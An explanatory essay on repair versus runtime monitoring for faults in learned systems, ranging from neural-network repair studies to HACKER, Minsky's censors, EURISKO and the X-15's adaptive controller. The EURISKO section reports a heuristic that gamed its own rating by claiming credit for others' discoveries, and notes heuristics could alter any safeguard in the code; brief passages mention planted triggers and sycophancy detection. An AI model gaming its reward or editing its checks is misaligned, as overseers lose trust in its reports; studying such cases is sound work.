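# Repair versus Runtime Monitoring as Strategies for Faults in Learning Systems

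## What are repair and runtime monitoring, and where is the line between them?

Repair and runtime monitoring are two strategies for dealing with faults in learned components. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from instructions a person wrote, such as an image classifier, a learned flight controller or a language model. Repair changes the faulty component. Runtime monitoring leaves the component unchanged and adds a separate part that checks it during operation and triggers a response when it detects a fault. Engineers of conventional hardware and software have faced the same choice for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

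### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how computing systems go wrong as a chain of faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a component. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong behaviour that a user or another component can see. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error may never become a failure, because the system may not use the wrong part of its state or may overwrite it in time.

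Suppose a car has a camera and a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. The network reads nearly all of them correctly, but at dusk it mistakes a 50 sign for an 80. The fault is in the network's parameters (or weights), the numbers set by training, perhaps because the training photographs showed few signs in low orange light. The fault is dormant during the day and becomes active at dusk, when the network's internal values shift towards 80 (the error) and it reports 80 (the failure). For the car as a whole, that report is a fault in one of its parts. If the car also carries a map of speed limits and obeys the lower figure, it stays within the limit and nobody outside sees anything wrong.

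### Why the fault is hard to locate

A programmer can usually trace a bug to a line or a few lines of code. The sign reader has no such line, since its code multiplies and adds numbers correctly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, point out that a deep-learning system's decision logic also depends on the network's structure, the training settings and the data, and that training the same system again can give a different result. They tested tools that look for mistakes in training programs, such as a badly chosen learning rate. The best average recall was 0.31, which means the tool found less than a third of the known faults, and the best average precision was 0.23. When they also accepted other changes that worked as well as the known fix, the best recall rose to 0.61. A faulty network can have several equally good fixes, in which case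 it is unclear where the fault is located. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did much better on the task, with an average recall of 0.91. But these were the kind of mistakes developers make when they write a training program, and the dusk fault can arise without any.

Finding the fault in the parameters themselves is harder still, although recent work has made some progress on very small networks. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks of 433 parameters to decide which radiotherapy planning requests a physicist should see, and planted flaws through the training data. They then gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 the written protocol and the raw weights, with no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired each of those 16, changing a median of three parameters.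 So a fault is sometimes confined to a few weights. However, the model found only one of the three hidden triggers, and the other flaws it found were all visible in single units of the network, where simple statistics also picked them out.

A network's size also affects how well a language model can read its weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. A practical sign reader is much larger, usually with millions of parameters. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues found that a language model could not tell from weights alone which of two other language models was sycophantic, but could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

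The specification is often the bigger obstacle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a well-defined specification first among the safety problems of learned perception. Engineers train a sign reader because nobody can write down what a 50 sign looks like in every light. Without such a description, there is no complete test, and the faulty network will pass a test set drawn from the same daytime photographs as its training set. The radiotherapy protocol, by contrast, could be turned into code, and checking all 21 main networks against it took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

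Finally, many behaviours share the same parameters, so even a correct diagnosis does not show what else a change will disturb. The network that misreads the 50 sign at dusk uses the same weights to read it at noon and to read the 80 sign at all hours. Conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by further training on labelled examples, also repaired the radiotherapy networks, but it changed nearly every parameter.

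### What repair does to the sign reader

Engineers can repair a learned component in four ways. They can retrain all or part of it on data that includes the failing cases, edit selected parameters, add a small patch that corrects particular behaviour, or restore an earlier version, which helps only if an update introduced the fault. *RepTran* (2026) reserves the word "repair" for controlled changes and treats full retraining as a complement to it, while *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that retrain on selected or augmented data. The broader usage suits a comparison with monitoring because retraining also changes the network.

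Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, state the two aims of repair formally. Call the original network M and the repaired one M′. First, for every known failing input x with correct answer y, M′(x) = y. Second, on all other data the answers of M′ should differ as little as possible from those of M. The second aim is locality, the degree to which a repair leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Where locality fails, the result may be a regression: behaviour that was correct before the repair and is wrong after it. You and colleagues measure regressions as

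P( M′(x) ≠ y | M(x) = y ),

the probability that the repaired network gets an input wrong, given that the original got it right.

To repair the sign reader by retraining, engineers must know that it fails on 50 signs at dusk and have correctly labelled photographs of such signs. To edit parameters, they must also know which ones to change. If the repair succeeds, the network reads the sign at dusk and the car needs no extra machinery. Engineers are still uncertain about the rest of the network's behaviour, and reading the weights does not yet settle that. In the radiotherapy study, Claude Opus 5.5 cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pushed to answer.

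### What a monitor does to it

A runtime monitor consists of a detector and a response. For the sign reader, the detector might compare each reading with the map, or with readings of the same sign a moment earlier. The detector has to pick up some symptom of the network's failure while there is still time to act, but it does not have to identify the cause.

Four responses can follow an alarm:

- The monitor can block the output. The car discards the reading of 80 and keeps the previous limit.
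- It can correct the output, for instance by brightening the image and having the network read it again, or by substituting the map's figure.
- It can switch to a fallback, a simpler or more trusted component. Here that might be a speed controller that ignores the camera and drives cautiously.
- It can call a person, in this case the driver.

None of these responses is safe in every situation. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a simple fallback is hard to build for vision, because a controller often cannot detect what is on the road without a learned component. Handing control to the driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots and vehicles, adds that detection alone does not prevent harm, and that stopping safely does not complete the system's task. For this reason,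 *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify an alarm threshold, the required response, its deadline and who has the authority to resolve the event for each condition they monitor.

The network still reads 80 at every dusk. If it misreads 40 signs over a winter and the monitor flags 30 of them, the monitor's coverage, the share of failures it catches, is 75%, and the other ten are misses. If the monitor also flags 200 correct readings, those are false alarms, and each one delays or annoys the driver. But the monitor may also catch a misread 60 sign in fog, a fault that nobody has diagnosed and that a repair for dusk would not fix.

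A monitor can also compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices the fault is still there, which is called masking. If the map always corrects the reading, the engineers may never learn about the problem at dusk. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual loss of protection. In the car, the map might slowly go out of date while it is the only defence against a fault that nobody knows about.

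### Three borderline cases

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish repair from fault tolerance because repair involves an external agent, such as a technician or a remote reload of software. Fault tolerance, which includes runtime monitoring, detects errors and recovers from them without one. Another test is whether the component itself has changed. The two tests usually give the same result, but they classify some designs differently.

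A patch network that handles only failing inputs has features of both repair and monitoring. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) freezes a trained image classifier and adds a small "patch gate" and a small patch network. For each input, the gate estimates whether the classifier is about to fail and at which stage of its processing. If the estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the patch network corrects the internal values at that stage, and the classifier carries on from there. Fang and colleagues call this repair, and You and colleagues list it among the methods for fixing models. As in a repair, engineers collect failing examples, train the patch on them and install it. But the original parameters stay as they were, and the gate decides input by input whether to intervene. The gate is therefore a detector, which can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the patch is a correcting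 response. Together they are a monitor inside the network if the component is the original classifier, and a repair if the component is the whole assembly. The patch in PRUNE is closer to ordinary repair, because its trigger is calculated from the network's own geometry instead of estimated by a trained detector, and confines the patch to a small region around the targeted input.

A component that retrains itself during operation is also hard to classify. Imagine that the sign reader compares its distant reading of each sign with a clearer view from close up, and adjusts its weights whenever the two disagree. This is repair in that the parameters change, but no external agent takes part, and Avižienis and colleagues list "self-repair" as a synonym for fault tolerance. Like a monitor, the component needs a signal during operation that shows when it was wrong, and if the close-up view is also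 wrong, it will learn the mistake. Like any repair, it can cause regressions, and here nobody tests the new version before the car uses it. After a season of driving at dusk, for example, it might read signs less accurately at noon. Machine-learning researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Ferreira and colleagues describe a slower loop that is common in industry, in which the system stores frames while it runs, people or other models label them later, and engineers retrain offline. If a monitor selects the frames, its alarms determine which data the repair uses. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this kind of overlap, noting that repair itself counts as fault tolerance once the system includes the people who carry it out.

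Developers can also address a fault by adding an instruction to a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI took months to trace the habit to a reward signal. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, it had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to responses without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, which is repair at the source. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, a coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never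 Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also forbids mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The instruction changes no weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. In these respects it resembles a monitor. But it has no detector to trigger it, and it applies to every response before the response is generated. It is probably best described as a repair of the product but not of the model. Avižienis and colleagues include this kind of repair in their account of maintenance, in which a workaround or patch may isolate a fault before anyone removes it.

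*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) found that the plain instruction "Generate safe responses." reduced toxic output only marginally, while a prefix of 50 trained vectors, placed before the input with the model's weights frozen, reduced it substantially. Both are outside the model, but only the prefix was trained on examples of the wanted behaviour.

### The questions on which the choice turns

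The choice between repair and monitoring depends first on whether anyone knows about the fault, and how precisely. Knowing that a car misreads the 50 sign at dusk is much more useful than knowing that it sometimes misreads signs. The choice also depends on how many inputs trigger the fault and how often the system encounters them. Monitoring further depends on whether a detector can recognise the failure before it causes harm, and whether a safe fallback is available at that moment and on that road.

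Repair also requires someone who can change the component. A carmaker that buys its sign reader from a supplier may not have the weights or the training data. Arif and colleagues designed their prefix for a similar situation, in which a vendor sends customers a small file between major releases of a model. No one can reach some hardware, such as that of a deep-space probe, after launch.

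## How did early AI programs deal with their own bugs?

A few AI programs of the 1970s and early 1980s wrote their own procedures and rules from experience, and needed ways to handle faults in them. Gerald Sussman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program that repaired its procedures. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who was also at MIT, argued that a mind should mostly leave its general methods alone and learn where not to use them. Douglas Lenat, at Stanford, built a program that used some of each approach, and reported what happened when it could rewrite nearly all of itself.

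### HACKER's repairs

Sussman's program HACKER wrote and debugged small programs for stacking toy blocks. In its simulated world, described in *Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973), a hand lifts one block at a time, so it cannot lift a block that has another on top. A built-in command, PUTON, moves a block or returns an error message if the move is impossible. HACKER began with one short procedure for putting a block on another. According to a comment in the procedure, before the move the block's top had to be clear and the destination had to have space for it.

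Suppose HACKER has to put block A on block B while C is sitting on A. PUTON returns an error, reporting that C is on A. HACKER traces the error to the comment, checks the comment against the positions of the blocks and finds that A's top is not clear. It then writes code to clear a block and inserts it before the call to PUTON. The new code removes whatever is on the block by calling the original procedure again, so it also works on taller stacks.

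The tower of three blocks involves a different kind of bug. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and HACKER's first program takes the two subgoals in the order they are written. It puts A on B and marks that fact as protected, so later steps must not undo it. Next it has to put B on C. The hand cannot lift B with A on top, so the program tries to move A to the table, and PUTON stops with the message "PROTECTION VIOLATION".

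HACKER then looks for a step where it could have acted differently. Moving A elsewhere would not help, because any move takes it off B. Making space on C first would not help either, because B would still need a clear top. So everything that followed from the subgoal "B on C" was forced. But the restriction on moving A only protected the result of the earlier subgoal. HACKER determines that it cannot achieve the subgoals in this order, so it moves the step that caused the conflict ahead of the one it disturbed. The new program puts B on C and then A on B, and it works for any three blocks that start on the table.

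The protection mechanism is a runtime monitor. Its detector compares each move with a list of protected facts, and its response to a violation is to block the move and start a repair. Without it, the program would have taken A off B, put B on C and finished with A on the table. HACKER might still have detected that the tower was wrong, but it would have had less information for finding the cause. The monitor stopped the run at the faulty step, while the record of how the program got there was still available.

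HACKER has another monitor for repairs that work but are poor. In one of Sussman's examples, blocks A and B both have to stand on block C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B, and its first repair is to push A to the edge afterwards. This works, but HACKER also checks for any block that it moves twice with nothing else moved in between, since it should have put such a block in the right place the first time. The monitor lets the run finish and leaves a note. HACKER then traces the two moves and changes the original instruction so that A goes straight to the edge. Sussman points out that the extra move is not only inefficient, because if the task also required other blocks on top of A and B, the hand might have to push whole towers.

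HACKER could find its bugs because the blocks world has exact rules, every illegal move produces an error message with a reason, and comments in the code state what each step is for. The misread speed-limit sign comes with none of these. The tower example was also a plan at first, as Sussman wrote in the January 1973 report that the debugging knowledge was "not yet coded". Sussman's August thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presents HACKER as a system that improves with practice. HACKER keeps its procedures in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem they solve, and writes a new one only if it finds none there that applies. It may then generalise the new procedure and add it to the library, so that later problems of the same type can start from debugged code.

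The reordering repair fails on a slightly harder version of the tower problem, described in Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024). The goal is the same, but C starts on top of A. If the program begins with "A on B", it takes C off and puts A on B, but must then undo that to move B. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C, which is still on A, and must then undo that to reach A. Sussman's rule of moving the offending step forward would switch from one order to the other and, after another protection violation, switch back. The solution is to interrupt one subgoal to work on the other: move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B.

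The fault is in the assumption that a program can complete subgoals one after another, in some order. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, notes that this "linear assumption" was still a sensible place to start. The number of possible orders is the factorial of the number of steps, so ten steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and no program can examine every order for a long plan. HACKER picked an order and fixed the conflicts that emerged. A later planner, NOAH, left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. HACKER could not have made that change to itself, because it repaired the programs it wrote, not the assumption behind them.

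### Minsky's censors

*Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1980) argues for runtime monitoring rather than repair. It proposes that jokes help people learn which lines of thought to avoid. This theory of humour rests on Minsky's view that common-sense logic is too unreliable to use without protection, and that nobody can repair it.

One of Minsky's examples is the word "near". A child may notice that ten is almost eleven, that eleven is almost twelve, and so on up to a hundred, so it seems to follow that ten is almost a hundred. Each step looks fine, and the rule behind it (if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C) is useful in ordinary life. Dropping the rule would mean losing all the cases where it works. Minsky suggests that people instead learn to avoid using it more than a few times in one argument.

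Bertrand Russell and other logicians found that ordinary reasoning breaks down over questions such as who shaves the barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself. They tried to repair it by building formal systems that prevent statements from referring to themselves. Minsky objected that these systems were much too complicated for everyday use. He also doubted that any mind could manage without self-reference, since it has to think about its own thinking. If he was right, the repair removed the paradox but caused a serious regression.

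Minsky concluded from cases like these that errors in a particular piece of knowledge are easy to fix by adding something. Someone who mistakes a large window for a door can add a note to their mental description of a door, saying to try the description of a window in circumstances like these. But changing a general method, such as picking whichever known description best fits a new situation, to fix one bad match will almost always make it worse at other matches. Minsky therefore thought that it "hardly ever pays to alter a general mechanism" because of a particular bug, and recommended building a censor, which remembers the bad result and suppresses it in future. His example is a child who grabs a sibling's toy. The parents should stop the grabbing without teaching the child never to take things it wants, which would make it helpless.

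Minsky describes two types of censor. The first stops a bad thought after it occurs. This type is easy to begin building because the thought itself is the trigger, but it does not prevent the thought from recurring. The second recognises precursors, the states of mind that tend to come before the bad thought, and redirects thinking before the thought occurs. To learn precursors, this censor needs a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory for the precursors it has identified, which may be numerous. Once it recognises a precursor, redirecting is fairly simple, because most precursors lead to several possible thoughts and blocking one leaves the others.

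In the car, a monitor that discards a reading of 80 because the map shows 50 is the type of censor that waits for an error. A monitor that detects low orange light and makes the car ignore the camera while it lasts would be acting on a precursor, and so would act sooner. It would also discard every sign that the network reads correctly at dusk, so acting early may bring more false alarms.

Minsky imagines a brain with two parts to show where censors might sit in a mind. The A-brain receives information from the world and acts on it. The B-brain receives information only from inside the A-brain and acts only on the A-brain. It does not need to know what the A-brain's activity means, as long as it can recognise conditions such as going round in circles. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) suggests some rules for the B-brain. If A seems to be repeating itself, B should make it stop and try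 something else. If A is absorbed in too much detail, B should make it take a higher-level view. If A appears to be making things worse, B should suppress it in favour of another part of the mind. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without mastering the client's profession.

One B-brain with this design could supervise many kinds of thinking. But it can detect only faults that leave a recognisable pattern inside A, and many do not. The sign reader performs the same sequence of calculations whether it arrives at 50 or 80, so a monitor that looked only for loops and lack of progress would miss the fault at dusk. Minsky's evidence for censors is also thin, consisting of examples and introspection, and he admits that knowledge of what not to do is hard to study because it never shows up in behaviour.

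### Exceptions to rules

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) contains the best-known version of the principle, in a section titled *The Exception Principle*. Minsky argues that a rule that holds in almost every case is seldom worth changing, and that it is better to collect its exceptions separately. Children who have learned that birds can fly can add penguins and ostriches to the rule as exceptions without harm. But a rule that also excluded birds that are dead, caged, injured, stuck in cement or too traumatised to fly would be too cumbersome to use and still incomplete.

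Minsky's principle is partly a claim about what rules are for. A child can easily learn a great deal from the everyday idea of a fish as a streamlined animal that lives in water and swims by wriggling, even though it wrongly includes whales. Biologists have revised the idea to take account of lungs, gills and ancestry, but their version is less useful for working out where an animal lives or whether it is easy to catch. Minsky makes one exception to his principle for the sciences, where changing the rule is worth the trouble because people have to explain every anomaly.

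In the section *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors* of his later book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky argues that when a mental resource has worked so well that others have come to rely on it, changing it is more likely to damage them. He recommends leaving it as it is and adding critics, his general term for parts of the mind that recognise particular mistakes, to step in where it is known to fail. An imaginary student in the book asks why the brain cannot just break the connections that led to a mistake. Minsky answers that other behaviour may depend on the same connections, and that breaking them would remove the chance to find out what went wrong. An imaginary programmer agrees, saying that new programs often contain large sections of old code because nobody remembers how it works and everyone is afraid to change it.

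Patrick Winston, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, tried to turn the idea into a method of machine learning. His *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors*, from the early 1980s, combines earlier work on learning from precedents and from near misses (examples that only just fail to fit a concept) with censors that prevent a program from misapplying a procedure. Winston's if-then rules can also have "unless" conditions. For example, if something is a bird, then it can fly, unless it is an ostrich. As the program encounters more exceptions, it adds more "unless" conditions and leaves the "if" and "then" parts of the rule unchanged.

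In 1983 the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had read Winston's paper, sketched a version in formal logic. Each sentence has a label, and one sentence can switch off another by referring to its label:

L_bird(x): bird(x) ⊃ can-fly(x)

L_ostrich(x): ostrich(x) ⊃ inhibit(L_bird(x))

The symbol ⊃ means "implies". If Joe is a bird, the first line allows the conclusion that Joe can fly. If Joe also turns out to be an ostrich, the second line inhibits the first for Joe, and the conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because an extra fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in standard logic. The second line inhibits the first for all ostriches but doesn't affect what the program concludes about sparrows. Repairs are meant to be local in this way, and here the form of the sentences guarantees it, provided that the program classifies ostriches correctly.

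McCarthy also saw that inhibitions between sentences can become hard to interpret when they cross, for example when two sentences inhibit each other, and he was inclined to ban most such cases. A few exceptions to one rule are easy to understand, but a large collection of censors that act on one another has its own bugs.

### What happened when EURISKO changed itself

Lenat's program EURISKO was closer to an experiment. It searched for new concepts in fields including mathematics, chip design and a naval war game set in space, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1981) lists several ways new heuristics arise. In one, which resembles Minsky's principle, someone notices an exception to a general heuristic and writes a more specialised one that takes precedence over it. Others involve generalising old heuristics or drawing analogies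 between them.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, so heuristics could examine, modify and create other heuristics. Each one had a numerical rating, its Worth, that rose or fell with its apparent usefulness. EURISKO could also change much of its own code, including the code that decided what to work on next.

In one episode, EURISKO used both repair and censorship. Because a heuristic named H12 had succeeded many times, EURISKO tried to generalise it by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version, H12′, passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO detected this and deleted H12′. It also wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier. One prohibited replacing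 "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising that kind of test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective anywhere.

These are censors that act on precursors, and most of them were far too broad. EURISKO was designed to allow for this. It gave each new prohibition only some chance of being obeyed and recorded how well the prohibition worked. The first one and a variant of the second eventually became permanent. Minsky's paper barely covers how to remove a bad censor, and putting new censors on probation, as EURISKO did, is a reasonable solution.

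The trouble was worse when heuristics affected the ratings. One of the first that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why, so he watched it closely. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had done none of the work. Lenat could have deleted H59, but other heuristics could do something similar. He found this kind of problem particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

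In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all heuristics created by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was one of the first it deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat rightly calls this lucky. No safeguard was involved, and EURISKO could have lost much of what it had learned if it had deleted the heuristics in a different order.

The results were no better when EURISKO edited its own control code. Lenat had stored the control structure as data so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its changes "always resulted in bugs". Storing it this way was useful for monitoring instead. EURISKO could explain to a user what it was doing and why. It recorded how long each function normally took, which helped it detect when it might be in an endless loop. It could also find rules whose quick preliminary test took longer than the full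 test that followed, a fault that came up many times, and have them corrected.

EURISKO's attempts to speed up its own program had mixed results. Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in, has a thorough test of whether two things are equal and a faster, stricter one. EURISKO discovered how the two tests were related and began to replace the thorough test with the fast one in its code. Most of these replacements were "downright bugs", according to Lenat, though a few were improvements.

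While EURISKO was designing fleets for the war game, Lenat also reviewed its work about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded ones he liked. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat attributed the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. It is difficult to say how well EURISKO's own mixture of deletion and censorship worked, because Lenat was catching some of what it missed.

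### How far Minsky's argument holds

EURISKO's failures fit Minsky's warning well. Lenat concluded that large programs have thousands of interdependent parts, so a random change is much more likely to cause an error than an improvement. Everything else in EURISKO depended on its control code, and changing that code never went well. Neural networks use the same parameters for many behaviours, and researchers have since measured the side effects of altering those parameters. The argument is strongest for components like these, which work nearly all the time and whose internal dependencies nobody fully understands.

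How much damage a change does also depends on how the component is built. Lenat's early attempts to have heuristics modify one another gave terrible results "time after time". Each heuristic at first consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions. He gradually divided these among dozens of smaller slots, each with a known purpose, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. The same operations for combining and altering code then began to produce valid heuristics at a high rate. HACKER's comments helped in a similar way by recording which steps depended on which facts. So a designer can make repair easier in advance by separating the parts. Minsky called for something like this in 1994, when he proposed that AI needed "insulationists" to keep the subsystems of a mind from interfering with one another. He was thinking mainly of preventing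 one failure from spreading, but the same separation limits the side effects of a repair.

Minsky's case is weaker when many exceptions have a common cause. HACKER's bug affected every tower of three that the program had to build from blocks on the table. Ten blocks can make 720 different towers of three, and HACKER's repair fixed all of them at once. Censors that each recorded one failed tower would need 720 separate failures to do the same. A more general censor, which stopped the program from placing the top block before the middle one, would be just as effective. But someone would first have to work out the cause of the failures, and they could then correct the program instead.

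Even the list of flightless birds has some pattern to it. The caged bird and the one in cement are both held in place, so one condition covers them and many other cases that nobody has thought of. People find a similar pattern in Minsky's example of nearness. After enough bad experiences, he says, they realise that the problem is not peculiar to "near", and that they should be wary of applying any rule of inference too many times in a row. So it seems that a learner should start by recording exceptions, since it can't know at first which belong together, and should keep looking through the record for patterns. Minsky's allowance for science may apply more widely than he suggests, because engineers often have to explain their exceptions too.

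A large collection of censors can also block too many good ideas, even if each censor rarely makes a mistake. Minsky thought that a person might accumulate millions of censors. Suppose that each one wrongly blocks one good idea in 10,000, and that their mistakes are independent. About 90% of good ideas would then get past 1,000 censors, 37% would get past 10,000, and practically none would get past a million. Real censors would do better, because most would apply only in narrow circumstances and many would make the same mistakes. Censors can also go out of date. Lenat observed in 1981 that a heuristic may stop being valid as the world changes, and the same must be true of a prohibition. An outdated prohibition may be harder to notice, because a censor that always blocks an action also prevents anyone from finding out that the action has become safe.

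Minsky recognised part of this problem in *The Emotion Machine*, where a student objects that a mind protected from every mistake might become so conservative that it would hardly ever have a new idea. Minsky agrees that some experts know so many ways for a project to go wrong that they find it hard to explore anything new. His remedy is to switch most critics off while looking for ideas, switch many of them back on to examine the results, and then pursue one promising approach until a critic detects a problem. This is plausible for thinking, where a bad idea does no harm until someone acts on it, but it would be much riskier in a system whose outputs take effect at once.

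In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky says that censors also slow a program down, because inhibiting bad options while it is running takes longer than never generating them. He would prefer to compile what the censors have learned into the process that generates the options, so that people leaving a room, for example, do not even think of jumping out of the window. But that requires changing the general mechanism. Censors were supposed to make such changes unnecessary, and the changes could have the side effects he warned about.

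## What did control engineers learn from systems that adjust themselves?

Minsky advised against altering a general mechanism because of a particular bug. Since the 1940s, control engineers have built machines that alter themselves in this way, changing their own settings while they run whenever an error appears. These machines are simple enough to describe with equations, so engineers have often been able to work out why one failed.

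### Ashby's homeostat

Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, completed the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each magnet's position determined the current its unit sent to the others, and those currents moved the other magnets. With some wirings all four magnets settled in the middle, and with others they swung to the ends of their range.

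Each unit monitored its own magnet. If the magnet went outside its limits, a stepping switch moved to a new set of connections, with values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch moved again. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine came to rest only when its behaviour kept the critical variables within their limits. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so there were 390,625 possible wirings.

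The homeostat used a monitor to start repairs, and the repairs needed no diagnosis because they were random. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain* recounts that the machine could even adapt to constraints that were not in its specification. In one demonstration, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the homeostat still found a wiring that worked.

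Random repair is slow in larger systems. If a machine has to meet ten independent requirements at once, and a random wiring meets each of them half the time, it will need about 1,000 tries on average. The machine also has to run each bad wiring to find out that it fails, which did no harm to four magnets on a bench, but an aircraft could not survive many such tests.

### Adaptive control

A controller turns a command into action, as an autopilot turns a pilot's command into movements of the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. Its gains are the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts. Engineers choose gains to suit a particular aircraft and set of conditions, and the gains become wrong if an aileron is damaged or the air gets thinner. An adaptive controller continuously corrects its gains, using the difference between the intended and actual motion to determine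 which way to change them.

*Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) introduces the method with the roll of an aircraft:

dp/dt = L_p p + L_δ δ

Here p is the roll rate and δ is the deflection of the ailerons. L_p represents how strongly the air damps the roll, and L_δ how strongly the ailerons drive it. Engineers do not know either number exactly. The controller sets the ailerons using the pilot's command r and the measured roll rate:

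δ = k_r r + k_p p

The gains k_r and k_p are the parameters to adjust. A reference model, which is an equation for how the aircraft ought to respond, supplies a desired roll rate p_m. The error is e = p_m − p, and a basic update law is

dk_r/dt = γ r e  and  dk_p/dt = γ p e,

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Each gain changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on.

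Suppose the pilot commands a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, but an aileron is damaged and the aircraft rolls at only 6. Once the reference model has reached 10, the error is 4. Both products are positive, so both gains rise, the ailerons move further and the error shrinks. When the aircraft matches the model, the error is zero and the gains stop changing.

Changing the gains repairs the controller, whose old gains no longer suited the aircraft. But the aileron is still damaged, so for the aircraft as a whole the change only compensates for the damage, and it can mask it. The law also has no alarm threshold. Any error changes the gains, whatever its size or cause.

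### The X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It was a demanding test for a controller because its control surfaces were very effective in dense air and almost useless at the top of a high flight, where small rockets took over. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, used Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

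The MH-96 had a reference model, but it adjusted its gains by a cruder rule than the one above. A higher gain generally makes an aircraft follow commands more closely, until the controls start to oscillate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* how the MH-96 stayed close to that point. A filter picked out the part of the control signal at frequencies where oscillation was likely to begin. The controller raised the gain when this part was smaller than a fixed threshold and lowered the gain when it was larger.

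The X-15-3's adaptive control system worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and rates the X-15-3 above the other two aircraft outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. The designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely. Engineers once coated one half of the tail with half an inch of experimental material, and it had no effect on the handling.

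The system also masked faults very well. Ten electronic faults occurred over the 65 flights, and pilots noticed only one, which they took for a problem with the aircraft's trim. Maintenance technicians found eight of the others on the ground. If one of the two duplicate channels failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. The controller also compensated automatically when the landing gear came down, which made pilots uneasy because they were used to feeling a change as a sign that the gear had moved.

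The gain was often wrong, however. Electrical noise and sharp movements of the stick contained some of the frequencies that the filter picked out, so they lowered the gain when there was no oscillation. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls hid the start of an oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become dense enough to make that dangerous. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all their available movement. Large, slow signals had also driven the electronics to their limits, which blocked the faster oscillation from reaching the filter, so the MH-96 raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

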